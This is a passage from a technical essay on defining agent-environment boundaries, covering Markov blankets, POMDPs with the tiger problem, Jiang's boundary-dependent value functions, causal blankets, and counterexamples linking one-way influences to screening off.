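The retraction did not settle the matter for Critch, Demski's main target. As a commenter pointed out, Critch's boundary is a function of the world's state, so it can move with the grasshopper. But Critch also needs S to be an input and A an output, which are causal notions. Demski still worried that variables with no clear relation to a causal graph may not have causal properties at all. If A is the tension in the grasshopper's leg muscles, countless arrangements of molecules produce the same tension,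 and they need not all have the same effects. It is then unclear what it means to change A and leave everything else alone.

Another commenter suggested fixing this by building a second, coarser causal model whose variables are functions of the physical ones, and requiring every intervention on the physical model to correspond to an intervention on the coarser one. That would give "increase the muscle tension" a definite meaning, but it would require a coarse model with the right variables, and nobody in the exchange offered a method for finding one.

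Some later work takes the boundary as given. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines a Markov process with an explicit boundary for agents that are part of a larger computation, and compares it to a Markov blanket. *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (2026) begins by dividing the world into the agent, the external world, and the observations and actions that connect them.

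## Third view: the modeller sets the interface, as in a POMDP

On the third view, the modeller chooses how to divide a blanket into sensory and active states rather than discovering the division in the system. An engineer building a robot makes the same kind of choice when deciding which readings reach the control program and which commands the program can send. Those readings and commands become the robot's observations and actions. The view also applies to natural systems such as bacteria. The standard way to specify these choices is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which an agent picks actions and sees only observations of a hidden state.

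### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, presented the model to AI researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. With E for the hidden state and S for the observation, a POMDP consists of:

- a set of hidden states e of the environment
- a set of actions a
- a transition kernel T(e, a, e′), the probability that the environment moves to e′ if the agent takes action a in state e
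- a set of observations s
- an observation kernel O(e′, a, s), the probability of observing s when action a has led to state e′
- a reward R(e, a), the immediate payoff to expect from taking action a in state e.

A kernel is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each setting of its inputs. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

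Because the agent can't see e, it has to rely on its past actions and observations. It can summarise them in a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(e) to each hidden state. After action a and observation s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(e′) = O(e′, a, s) Σₑ T(e, a, e′) b(e) ÷ p(s | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O increases the weight of states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief state summarises everything in the agent's past that is relevant to the hidden state, so knowing more about that past would not help the agent get more reward.

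### Listening for a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

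At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the observation changes the belief. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the probability becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left raises it to

(0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

A second sound from the right would instead have returned it to 0.5.

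If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). That is −45 before the agent has heard anything (p = 0.5), −6.5 after one sound from the left (p = 0.85) and about 6.7 after two (p ≈ 0.97), so one sound is not enough to justify opening a door. In the long run, the best policy is to keep listening until one side is two sounds ahead. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent should wait until one side is five ahead.

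An agent can follow this policy without storing probabilities. It would make the same choices using a counter with five settings, from two more sounds on the left to two more on the right, or a complete recording of every sound since the last door opened. The POMDP specifies the environment and the interface but not the agent's memory, so we can't tell from it which of these is inside the agent.

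### Adding an agent to the model

A POMDP on its own has no Markov blanket. A blanket is a property of a joint probability distribution, and the actions in a POMDP don't have a distribution. The transition kernel gives the consequences of opening a door, but the model doesn't specify how often the agent opens one. We have to add a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to determine that.

Different policies in the same POMDP can produce different independences between M and E. Suppose one agent always listens and keeps count of what it hears. Its count becomes a good guide to where the tiger is, and it adds information beyond the latest sound because it also reflects earlier ones. Another agent opens a random door at every step. The tiger keeps moving at random, and what the agent hears after opening a door is pure noise, so its memory carries no information about where the tiger is now, and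 M and E are independent without conditioning on anything. In both cases, the tiger can influence the sounds and the doors can influence the tiger.

The kernels set the direction of influence. A is an input to T, so actions affect the environment, and S is an output of O, so the environment affects observations. The agent can use Bayes' rule to infer the tiger's location from the sound, but the sound doesn't move the tiger, because the modeller wrote O to describe how sounds arise. In the sugar and enzyme example, we could not tell from a table of frequencies whether the receptor was a sensor or a pump. In a POMDP, the modeller decides this before any data come in.

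To turn a POMDP into a process on E, S, A and M, we add a memory M and a policy that reads it, and let the environment and agent take turns. On the environment's turn, E changes according to T and generates a new S through O, while A and M stay fixed. On the agent's turn, M updates using S, A and its previous value, and the policy then selects a new A, while E and S stay fixed. Critch's infiltration and exfiltration are both zero because E affects A and M only through S, and M affects E and S only through A.

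The turns matter because if we treat a whole round as one time step, ordinary listening counts as infiltration, just as ordinary seeing did with Critch's longer steps. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5, one round of listening leaks 1 − H(0.85) ≈ 0.39 bits.

If we ignore the turns on which a variable merely waits, the process uses eight of the sixteen possible direct influences:

| Direct influence | from E | from S | from A | from M |
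|---|---|---|---|---|
| on E | used | unused | used | none |
| on S | used | unused | used | none |
| on A | none | unused | unused | used |
| on M | none | used | used | used |

"None" marks the four influences that the drift equations rule out, and a POMDP with a policy has none of them either. "Unused" marks four that the drift equations allow but a standard POMDP doesn't include. Two of these depend only on how we write the agent, since we could let the policy respond directly to the latest sound, or to its own last action, without changing the POMDP.

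The other two reflect a difference in what a sensory state is. In the drift equations, S has memory, so a receptor that was occupied a moment ago is probably still occupied. S can also act on E directly, as when a receptor binds a sugar molecule, removing it from the surroundings. In a standard POMDP, the observation is drawn afresh each round and affects only the agent. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that other probabilistic models of sensing and acting are also sparser than Friston's. They often leave out any influence of sensors on the outside, of actuators on the inside, and of sensors and actuators on each other.

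We can also translate in the other direction, turning a process that has the one-way influence pattern into a model of the environment by deleting the rules for A and M. This leaves a rule for how E and S change, with A as a free input. If S has a memory or acts on E, we can still write the model as a standard POMDP by making the pair (E, S) the hidden state and the value of S the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues do something similar for observations that depend on the previous state, and note that the only drawback is a larger state space. But the physical sensor is now part of the environment, and only its reading remains at the interface.

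If we delete the rule for M alone, the actuators become part of the environment too. They still follow their own equation, and the agent's action is now the signal that the inside sends them. We can therefore model the same system as two POMDPs with different actions, and its equations don't determine which to use. Neither POMDP has a reward, because the equations describe only what the system does.

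### Where to draw the line

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, the usual rule is that anything an agent can't change at will belongs to its environment. This puts a robot's motors, joints and sensors outside the agent, along with an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The machinery that computes the rewards is also outside, even when it is inside the body, because an agent that could set its own rewards would have no task. Since the rule is about control, an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still find its task hard, as a person can with a Rubik's cube.

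This rule puts muscles in the environment, whereas Da Costa and colleagues group them with the nervous system as things over which the agent has agency. Both views appeal to control, but they disagree because a person controls an arm well enough for most purposes but can't make it do just anything, and how much control is enough depends on the question. A driver's actions could be muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, the forces on the tyres or choices of destination, depending on the modeller's purpose. One robot can also contain several agents, with a high-level planner's decisions forming part of a lower-level controller's environment.

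*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the modeller's choice of boundary can change the optimal value function, which gives the reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and playing perfectly from then on. For example, a program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which then supplies small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones and discards detail. The program behaves the same way under either description, but its optimal value function generally differs.

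Jiang's smallest example has two situations that occur equally often and only one available action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. If the modeller places this limitation inside the agent, there are two states with true values of 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong in both. If the modeller places it in the environment, there is one state with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 under the second and only −0.5 under the first. The guarantee of −0.5 is useless because no reward is below zero.

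The best policy can also change. If we draw the boundary so that the agent can access the computer's entire memory, including its pseudo-random number generator, every chance event in the game becomes predictable, and an expert player can exploit this. Jiang proves that demonstrations by an expert with a more detailed view can be completely useless to a learner with a less detailed one. By contrast, the average score of a fixed policy from the usual starting positions doesn't depend on the boundary, since we can measure it by playing many games.

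So some of the central quantities in the theory of agents, including what counts as optimal behaviour, depend on the modeller's choice of interface as well as on the physical system. However, the order of influence in Jiang's examples doesn't depend on this choice. Wherever the modeller places the interface, the game affects the large image, the large image affects the small one, and the small one affects the network.

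Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the line between actions and observations can move during an agent's life, as its control and understanding of its environment grow. Someone learning to type chooses finger movements and observes which letters appear, whereas for a practised typist the letters are more like actions.

A modeller can treat the eyes and muscles as a person's interface, but that doesn't prevent the environment from affecting the person in other ways. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) calls a setup "Cartesian" if only sensory information and motor outputs cross the border between agent and environment. A psychedelic mushroom violates this condition because it changes how a person thinks as well as what they see. So does an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. A POMDP can include a state in which no action has any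 effect, but nothing in its environment can rewrite the agent's rules for updating its memory and choosing its actions, because those rules are not part of the environment.

### Blankets in a model and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues make a related argument by distinguishing two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientist's statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Researchers use a Pearl blanket to identify which variables are relevant to an inference. This is an instrumentalist reading, on which a model is a useful device and its parts need not correspond to anything real. A Friston blanket is meant to explain how an agent that makes inferences comes to exist at all. Bruineberg and colleagues think the literature on free energy often relies on the established mathematics of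 Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets.

The knee-jerk reflex shows how a Markov blanket can fail to match an organism's boundary. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. If we treat the brain's command as internal and look for its blanket in a Bayesian network, the blanket contains the spinal neurons, which are a child of the command, and the hammer, which is a co-parent. The patient's boundary then includes the doctor's hammer. Counting the spinal neurons as internal too doesn't help, because someone could kick the leg, and the kick would then be in the blanket as another cause of the leg's movement.

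The blanket's location depends on how much detail the modeller includes. One could object that a network with the hammer in the blanket is too crude, because the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket, and we can always add more. The location also depends on the data, because scientists usually choose the simplest network that accounts for their data. For example, a brain scanner that averages over many neurons will not reveal a blanket around one of them.

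Bruineberg and colleagues find a similar choice in Friston's primordial soup. He built its network from electrochemical influences and ignored the mechanical forces between the particles, without explaining why.

These examples show that one can't read an agent's boundary off a Bayesian network without further assumptions, but they don't show that the boundary is unreal. Temperature also depends on the level of detail, since a single molecule has no temperature, yet a thermometer measures something real. But the realist needs a reason to prefer one level of detail to the others, and the definition of a Markov blanket doesn't provide one.

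In *The empire strikes back*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, Ramstead (2021) argues that nothing in the free energy principle requires realism about its models, and that the principle is a way to build testable models of an organism's boundary. This concedes much of what Bruineberg and colleagues want. It is also hard to reconcile with a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote as calling its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological".

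Ramstead also denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He argues that both are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings, just as 1 is the same number whether we treat it as a natural number or a real number. The settings still differ, since there are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1 but no natural numbers.

The comparison is fair as far as screening off goes, but the distinction still matters. Just as a fact about natural numbers may not hold for the reals, a fact about blankets in Bayesian networks may be false of systems that change over time, as the chain E → B → M showed.

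Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer the charge that the free energy principle confuses a model with the thing it models. They describe the principle as a model of systems that themselves behave like models. They argue that if a suitable blanket exists, a function maps the average internal state, for given values of the blanket, to the average external state. The internal states then work as an estimator of the external states, and they count any estimator as a representation. The counter in the tiger problem is a simple example. When it is one ahead on the left, it corresponds to a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, whether or not we say that the counter believes anything.

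This is a reasonable defence of talk about inference, but it doesn't tell us where the boundary is. Ramstead and colleagues write that using such a function "presupposes the existence of a partition". They also argue that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of such systems, but they assume that the systems model their surroundings optimally. A critic who doubts that the systems model anything has no reason to grant that assumption. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence and acknowledges that users of the principle could still mistake features of their model for features of the world.

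Hesp (2022), in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, looks for the missing justification in physics. He argues that a closed blanket emerges from local interactions between subsystems that are separable in time. Even if local interactions guarantee a blanket, neither this argument nor Friston's similar one from short-range forces shows that the blanket divides into a part that the inside can't directly influence and a part that the outside can't directly influence.

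Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, place interpretations of the blanket on a continuum between a tool and a real boundary. A researcher can start with a blanket as a convenient description, then add specific claims about mechanisms, such as how a cell produces and repairs its own membrane. With each added claim, the model describes more of the world.

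Seth and colleagues draw a similar distinction between being a model and having one. A Watt governor is a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. An observer can describe it as inferring the engine's speed, but it is better described as being a model of its surroundings than as having one. They suggest that we can justifiably say a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

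The tiger problem could give such a prediction. Suppose an animal in a similar experiment waits until one side is two sounds ahead. It might have a model of how reliable the sounds are, or it might just have a habit. If the experimenter lowers the reliability from 85% to 65% and gives the animal time to notice, an animal with a model should start waiting for a lead of five.

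## Fourth view: the split can be computed from how each side's past predicts the other's future

Someone who has only a recording of an animal and its surroundings doesn't know which signals carry the animal's observations and which carry its commands, but can still ask which features of its behaviour help to predict what happens around it next. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of prediction to define the active and sensory states of an agent X in an environment Y. The active states summarise what in X's past helps to predict Y's future, and the sensory states summarise what in Y's past helps to predict X's future. Together, they form a causal blanket.

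### Keeping only what matters to the other side

Suppose a dog (X) and a cat (Y) share a yard. At each step the dog sleeps, scratches, walks or barks, and it barks at random half the time. The cat runs with probability 0.9 just after a bark and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Whether the dog sleeps, scratches or walks makes no difference to the cat. To predict whether the cat will run, we can therefore replace the full record of the dog's behavior with its active state, a single bit that records whether the dog has just barked.

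Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it predicts some target as well as the full data does. A sufficient summary is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient summary. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) describes the minimal summary in information-theoretic terms as the sufficient one with the lowest entropy.

Causal blankets apply this idea to processes that unfold in time. Write X⁻ for the whole record of X up to and including the present, X′ for its next value, and likewise for Y. The active state A is a function of X⁻, the sensory state S is a function of Y⁻, and they satisfy

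p(Y′ | X⁻, Y⁻) = p(Y′ | A, Y⁻)
p(X′ | X⁻, Y⁻) = p(X′ | X⁻, S).

Rosas and colleagues call such summaries dynamical sufficient statistics, and the causal blanket consists of the minimal ones. Each equation also includes the predicted side's own record. If the cat runs every tenth step whatever the dog does, we can learn this pattern from the cat's record alone, so the pattern adds nothing to the dog's active state.

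To construct A, we sort the dog's possible pasts into groups. Two pasts x and x* belong to the same group if

p(Y′ | X⁻ = x, Y⁻ = y) = p(Y′ | X⁻ = x*, Y⁻ = y)

for every past y of the cat. The active state is the group that contains the dog's actual past. In the example there are two groups, one for pasts that end in a bark and one for all the others. We construct S by sorting the cat's pasts in the same way. Since this dog ignores the cat, all of the cat's pasts fall into one group, and S has only one possible value.

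Rosas and colleagues prove that a causal blanket always exists and is unique, apart from the names we give to the groups. The summary is sufficient because all the pasts in a group lead to the same prediction, so knowing the group lets us predict as well as knowing the past does. It is minimal because any other sufficient summary must also separate pasts that lead to different predictions, so it can divide the groups further but not merge them. We could compute any two minimal summaries from each other, so they would make the same distinctions.

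### Direction from time order

The equation for A has a direction, unlike screening off. It relates X's past to Y's next step, and swapping X and Y gives the equation for S.

The amount of prediction involved has a standard measure, transfer entropy, which is the number of bits that one process's past adds to a prediction of the other's next step. By a lemma of Rosas and colleagues, replacing the agent's whole past with its active state loses none of these bits:

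TE(X → Y) = I(X⁻; Y′ | Y⁻) = I(A; Y′ | Y⁻).

Without the dog's record, the chance that the cat will run is 0.5, so our uncertainty is one bit. Knowing whether the dog has just barked reduces it to H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits. The transfer entropy from dog to cat is therefore about 0.531 bits, whether we use the dog's entire history or only A. The transfer entropy from cat to dog is zero.

None of this requires a stationary density or a Markov assumption. If the cat runs only after two barks in a row, the dog's present behaviour isn't enough to predict the cat, but A can record whether the last two steps were both barks. If the cat slowly gets used to the noise, the probabilities change with time, and we can sort the pasts again at each step. An active state in this sense can be a fact about what the agent has been doing, and needn't be the position of a muscle or another body part.

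Such generality requires a lot of data in practice. The dog has four behaviours and the cat has two, so ten steps can produce more than a billion different joint records. If the probabilities also change with time, one long recording isn't enough, and we would need many repetitions of the same situation. Any practical procedure has to assume something about how far back the past matters.

### Recovering the four groups of states

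Rosas and colleagues show that their construction recovers Friston's labels in a discrete-time version of the drift equations, where each f gives the next value rather than a rate of change. Let X consist of A and M, and Y of E and S. The next values of E and S depend on their own present values and on A, so A is a sufficient summary of X's past. The next values of A and M depend on their own present values and on S, so S is a sufficient summary of Y's past.

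The computed states can be coarser than the original ones. If a cell's surroundings respond to how hard its filaments push but not to which filaments push, the computed active state includes only the total force. If every difference in S and A affects the other side, the computed states match S and A exactly.

This result requires putting S on the environment's side. Friston's "particle", which Ramstead and colleagues also use, groups S with A and M instead. If we give the algorithm the particle as X and only E as Y, the outside affects X by changing the receptors. The computed sensory state is then whatever in the surroundings changes them, which for the cell is the sugar. The receptors become active states, because the drift equations allow them to affect the outside. A third possibility is to count only M as the agent.

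| Variables in X | Variables in Y | Computed sensory state | Computed active state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, M | E, S | receptors | filaments |
| S, A, M | E | sugar | receptors and filaments |
| M | E, S, A | receptors and filaments | enzyme |

All three rows describe the same cell, so although the calculation finds the interface between two processes, the labels depend on where we have already put the border between them. The first row matches how Da Costa and colleagues group muscles with the nervous system, and the last row matches the usual rule in reinforcement learning.

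The patch of skin that the air cools and the blood warms is no longer a special problem. Its temperature is an active state if we count the patch as part of the agent, because it affects the air, and a sensory state if we count the patch as part of the environment, because it affects the blood. This is close to what Garrabrant wanted from Critch's theory, an active part that contains exactly the information flowing out. But the two summaries in a causal blanket come from opposite sides of the border, so they can't overlap as Garrabrant's could.

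This split also leaves no influence to count as a leak, because any outside influence on the internal process counts as sensory. In the earlier example of the overwritten bit, the transfer entropy from the external bit to the internal one equals Critch's infiltration, 0.052 bits per step, but the external bit is now the sensory state, so no influence bypasses it. A hammer blow to the skull would likewise count as a sensory event. Every pair of processes has a causal blanket, even two neighbouring rocks, so finding one can't show that a boundary is intact or that either process is an agent.

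### Earlier versions

Merging states that have the same effects is an older idea. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) take an agent's sensors and actuators as given and merge any states of the world that would produce the same sensor readings for every sequence of actions the agent could take. The merged states keep only the differences in the world that matter to the agent. They are Ay and Löhr's version of the Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as it exists for a particular animal. If a robot's only sensor is a light meter, a red lamp and a green lamp of equal brightness are the same to it, as long as nothing the robot can do would make the readings differ. Rosas and colleagues instead work out the interface between agent and world from the behaviour of the two sides.

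Two members of Rosas's team had already done this for Markov chains. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) group environment states that have the same influence on the agent's next memory state for every present memory state. They define actions the same way, with the roles of memory and environment exchanged, and credit the grouping method to earlier work. They also state a theorem that adding these sensory and active variables to the model leaves the joint behaviour of memory and environment unchanged, so the variables only make explicit what passes between the two. Causal blankets extend this method by replacing present states with whole records.

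Biehl and Polani, however, were not satisfied with starting from two fixed processes. In the Game of Life, a simulated world on a grid, patterns called gliders move across the grid, so no fixed set of squares is the glider, just as no fixed region of space was Demski's grasshopper. Biehl and Polani therefore represent an agent as a pattern that can occupy different variables at different times. Such a pattern performs an action if a different pattern could have occupied the same variables in exactly the same surroundings and gone on to do something else. In that case, no one could predict from the surroundings at that moment which of the two would happen.

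By this definition, purely random events can also be actions. Biehl and Polani leave it to other criteria, such as goal-directedness, to exclude them. Someone must also list the patterns that count as entities, so the method can follow a moving agent but doesn't identify which things are agents.

### Prediction without causation

One process can help predict another without causing it. Let X be a barometer's reading and Y a record of when it has rained. A falling reading helps to predict rain, even for someone who knows all the past rainfall, so the reading is classed as an active state, although changing it wouldn't affect the weather. If Y also includes the air pressure, the reading adds nothing to the prediction and is no longer misclassified. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that when the recording leaves out relevant variables, a causal blanket captures only what economists call Granger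 causality, meaning that one process's past improves predictions of another.

The opposite mistake, missing a real influence, is possible even when no relevant variable is left out. Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater whenever the last temperature reading was below 19 degrees. The temperature record already shows whether the heater is on, so the heater's record adds nothing to a prediction of the next temperature. The transfer entropy from heater to temperature is therefore zero, and the calculation gives the heater no active states even though it heats the room.

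If the thermostat disobeys its rule at random one time in a hundred, the calculation finds an active state again, because the recording now includes the same temperatures with the heater on and with it off. The transfer entropy is still at most H(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits per step, however powerful the heater is. Transfer entropy measures how much the agent's record improves our predictions, so it can be small even when the agent has a large effect on its surroundings.

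Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make a distinction that helps explain the thermostat case. A model can predict how an environment would respond to any sequence of actions, or only to sequences that the agent might carry out. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Predicting the result of any sequence of actions takes infinitely many predictive states, because runs without a reset can be any length and evidence about the bit keeps building up during them. But if the agent is a simple controller that always resets the bit after at most two steps of leaving it alone, five states are enough, plus one to mark actions that the controller never takes.

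A causal blanket computed from a recording can reflect only what the agent and environment did in that recording. If the dog could bite but never does in the recording, no value of its active state corresponds to biting. To learn what the heater or a bite would do, we need either an experiment or a known transition rule. Biehl and Polani assume such a rule from the start.

Baltieri and colleagues also group pasts by what they predict, but they look at the whole future instead of the next step, and they take the lists of actions and observations as given. Little work builds directly on causal blankets. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) cites the idea, but treats the body's sensors and actuators as a predefined interface between brain and environment.

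### What both sides do at the same moment

The equations for A and S each predict one side's next step. A perception–action loop describes the pair completely only if the two predictions can also be multiplied together:

p(X′, Y′ | X⁻, Y⁻) = p(X′ | X⁻, S) p(Y′ | Y⁻, A).

In the shared coin example, X and Y both copy a fresh toss at every step. Earlier tosses don't help to predict the next one, so all of X's pasts belong to one group, and so do all of Y's. S and A therefore have one possible value each, so the causal blanket is empty. Yet X and Y always match, so two of the four combinations of heads and tails occur half the time each and the other two never occur. The right-hand side instead gives each combination a probability of 1/4.

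Rosas and colleagues measure what the loop leaves out with a synergy term,

I(X′; Y′ | X⁻, Y⁻),

the number of bits that the two next steps share once we know both pasts. It is zero exactly when the factorisation holds. For the shared coin it is one bit. If each side independently misreads the coin a tenth of the time, they agree 82% of the time, and the term falls to 1 − H(0.18) ≈ 0.32 bits. Critch's measures missed the coin too, but Rosas and colleagues at least have a number that reveals the problem, though it has no direction and so can't be divided into sensing and acting.

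A large synergy term may just mean that the time steps are too long. Suppose the cat reacts to a bark within half a second, but we record both animals once a second. The bark and the flight fall within the same step, so the dog's past no longer helps predict the cat, and the 0.531 bits move from the transfer entropy to the synergy term. If we record four times a second, the bark again falls in an earlier step than the flight, and A reappears.

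The drift equations have a similar problem because they describe continuous time, whereas causal blankets need discrete steps. If we sample a continuous system at intervals, an internal state can change an active state, and that active state can change the surroundings, within a single interval. The computed active state must then include some information about M.

Shorter time steps can also mislead. If X reads the shared coin a moment before Y does, a fine enough recording will show X's past predicting Y's next step perfectly. The shared bit then appears as transfer entropy from X to Y, and the calculation assigns X an active state, as it did the barometer. The recording would look the same if Y were copying X. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to change X ourselves and see whether Y still followed the coin.

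## Whether one-way influences and screening off imply each other

The free energy principle needs both the one-way influence pattern and screening off. According to Biehl and colleagues, Friston's 2019 monograph claims that the first condition implies the second, so that one could find a blanket by inspecting a system's equations of motion. They prove that neither condition implies the other. Their examples have four variables each and concern present-state blankets. Whether the past of S and A would screen off better is a separate question.

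The claim does hold for systems at equilibrium. The equation J = (Q − Γ)H relates the direct influences between variables, given by J, to their conditional independence, given by H. At equilibrium there is no solenoidal flow, so Q is zero. Because Γ is diagonal, each entry of J is then the matching entry of H times a negative constant. Two variables therefore have no direct influence on each other exactly when they are independent given all the others.

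But at equilibrium every influence runs in both directions, so one-way influences require solenoidal flow. With solenoidal flow, a zero in J no longer guarantees a zero in H.

### One-way influences without screening off

In the first example from Biehl and colleagues, all four variables receive noise of equal strength (Γ is the identity matrix), and J is:

| Direct influence | from E | from S | from A | from M |
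|---|---|---|---|---|
| on E | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| on S | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| on A | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| on M | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

The four zeros are where the drift equations require them. The eigenvalues are −1/3 (twice), −1 and −7/3, so the system has a stationary density. The Lyapunov equation then gives H:

| | E | S | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 236/255 | 127/255 | 31/85 | −12/85 |
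| S | 127/255 | 274/255 | 206/255 | 31/85 |
| A | 31/85 | 206/255 | 274/255 | 127/255 |
| M | −12/85 | 31/85 | 127/255 | 236/255 |

The entry that links E to M is −12/85, so S and A don't screen them off. We can convert this into a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables once we know all the others:

−H_EM ÷ √(H_EE × H_MM) = (12/85) ÷ (236/255) = 9/59 ≈ 0.15.

Even when S and A are known, learning M reduces the variance of an estimate of E by about 2.3%, which corresponds to about 0.017 bits of additional information about E.

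As in the chain E → B → M, the dependence between E and M comes from the recent past. S pushes E and M in the same direction, and so does A. If S was high a moment ago, it pushed both E and M down, so they tend to be low together even among cases with the same present values of S and A.

### Screening off without one-way influences

The converse fails even in a very simple system. Suppose E and M influence each other, and S and A have no connection to either:

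dE/dt = −E + M + noise
dM/dt = −M − E + noise

M raises E and E lowers M, so the pair circulates. If their noises are independent and equally strong, the Lyapunov equation gives a covariance of zero, so E and M are independent at any moment. They remain independent given S and A, although each directly influences the other as strongly as it damps itself.

Such cases are easy to produce because any antisymmetric Q gives the same stationary density. We can take a system with a blanket, keep H as it is, and choose a new Q. The influence of M on E is then

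J_EM = Q_ES H_SM + Q_EA H_AM + Q_EM H_MM,

which is not zero for most choices of Q.

Biehl and colleagues give an example in which all four variables interact. Each variable damps itself with strength −1, the eight influences that the drift equations allow between different variables are all −1/2, and the four forbidden influences all have strength c. If c is zero, the system has the one-way pattern, and solving for H gives a partial correlation of about 0.10 between E and M. At c ≈ −0.08, a root of

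8c⁵ − 4c⁴ − 6c³ + 31c² + 40c + 3 = 0,

the partial correlation vanishes. E and M now push directly against each other, just hard enough to cancel their tendency to move together. A scientist with only snapshots of this system would find that S and A form an exact blanket, although all four of the forbidden influences are present.

### When two definitions give different labels

A system can also satisfy both conditions and still leave the labels in doubt. Biehl and colleagues construct one with these influences, where k = 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35:

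| Direct influence | from E | from S | from A | from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on E | −1 | −k | −k | 0 |
| on S | −k | −1 | −1/16 | 0 |
| on A | 0 | 1/16 | −1 | −k |
| on M | 0 | k | −k | −1 |

S pushes E and M in opposite directions, A pushes them in the same direction, and the two effects cancel. The inverse covariance matrix, rounded to two places, is:

| | E | S | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
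| E | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0 |
| S | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.18 |
| A | 0.18 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.35 |
| M | 0 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

S is sensory and A is active according to the one-way influence pattern. The definition by nested boundaries uses only the non-zero entries of H, and it classifies both S and A as active because the bottom row links M to both. The sensory states are then the next layer out, which is E, leaving no external states.

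This comparison follows directly from Biehl and colleagues' matrices, though they don't make it themselves because they built the system to test a later step in Friston's derivation.

Friston and colleagues could reply that this system lies outside the scope of their nested rule. In a linear system, the influence of one variable v on another variable u is a sum of terms:

J_uv = −Γ_u H_uv + Σᵢ Q_ui H_iv.

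Their definition of sparse coupling requires every term to be zero, and they exclude "edge cases" in which non-zero terms cancel. This system violates that condition because a term of about +0.18 from H_SM cancels against the terms that contain Q, which leaves M with no influence on S.

The stricter definition makes the two sets of labels agree, but one of the terms it sets to zero is Γ_u H_uv. Since Γ_u is positive, H_uv must be zero, which means u and v are independent given everything else. Friston and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence in the definition when they conclude that sparse coupling implies it.

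### How much dependence is left

Aguilera and colleagues studied how often the one-way pattern produces a blanket in linear systems whose variables influence each other only weakly. They write J = −I + C, where I is the identity matrix and C contains the small influences between variables, and they give every variable noise of strength ς². The inverse covariance matrix is then a series in powers of C:

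H = (1/ς²) [I − ½(C + Cᵀ) + ¼(CᵀC − CCᵀ) + …].

Each term has a simple meaning for the entry between E and M. The first-order term, ½(C + Cᵀ), contains their direct influences on each other, which the one-way pattern rules out. In the second-order term, CᵀC counts variables that E and M both influence, and the pattern rules those out too. But CCᵀ counts variables that influence both E and M, and the pattern allows S and A to do so. What remains is

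H_EM ≈ −(1/4ς²)(C_ES C_MSᵀ + C_EA C_MAᵀ).

If each group has one variable and all four influences are 0.1, the partial correlation is only about 0.005. The formula is inaccurate for the first matrix from Biehl and colleagues because influences of 2/3 are not weak. It gives −0.22 instead of the exact −0.14, though the sign is right.

The two products in the formula can cancel, as they do in the system where the definitions disagree. They also vanish for two particular shapes of loop:

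- In a ring, influence runs E → S → M → A → E. This is the simplest version of the perception–action loop. S has no influence on E and A has none on M, so each product contains a zero.
- In a chain, E–S–A–M, neighbours influence each other, but S has no direct influence on M and A has none on E.

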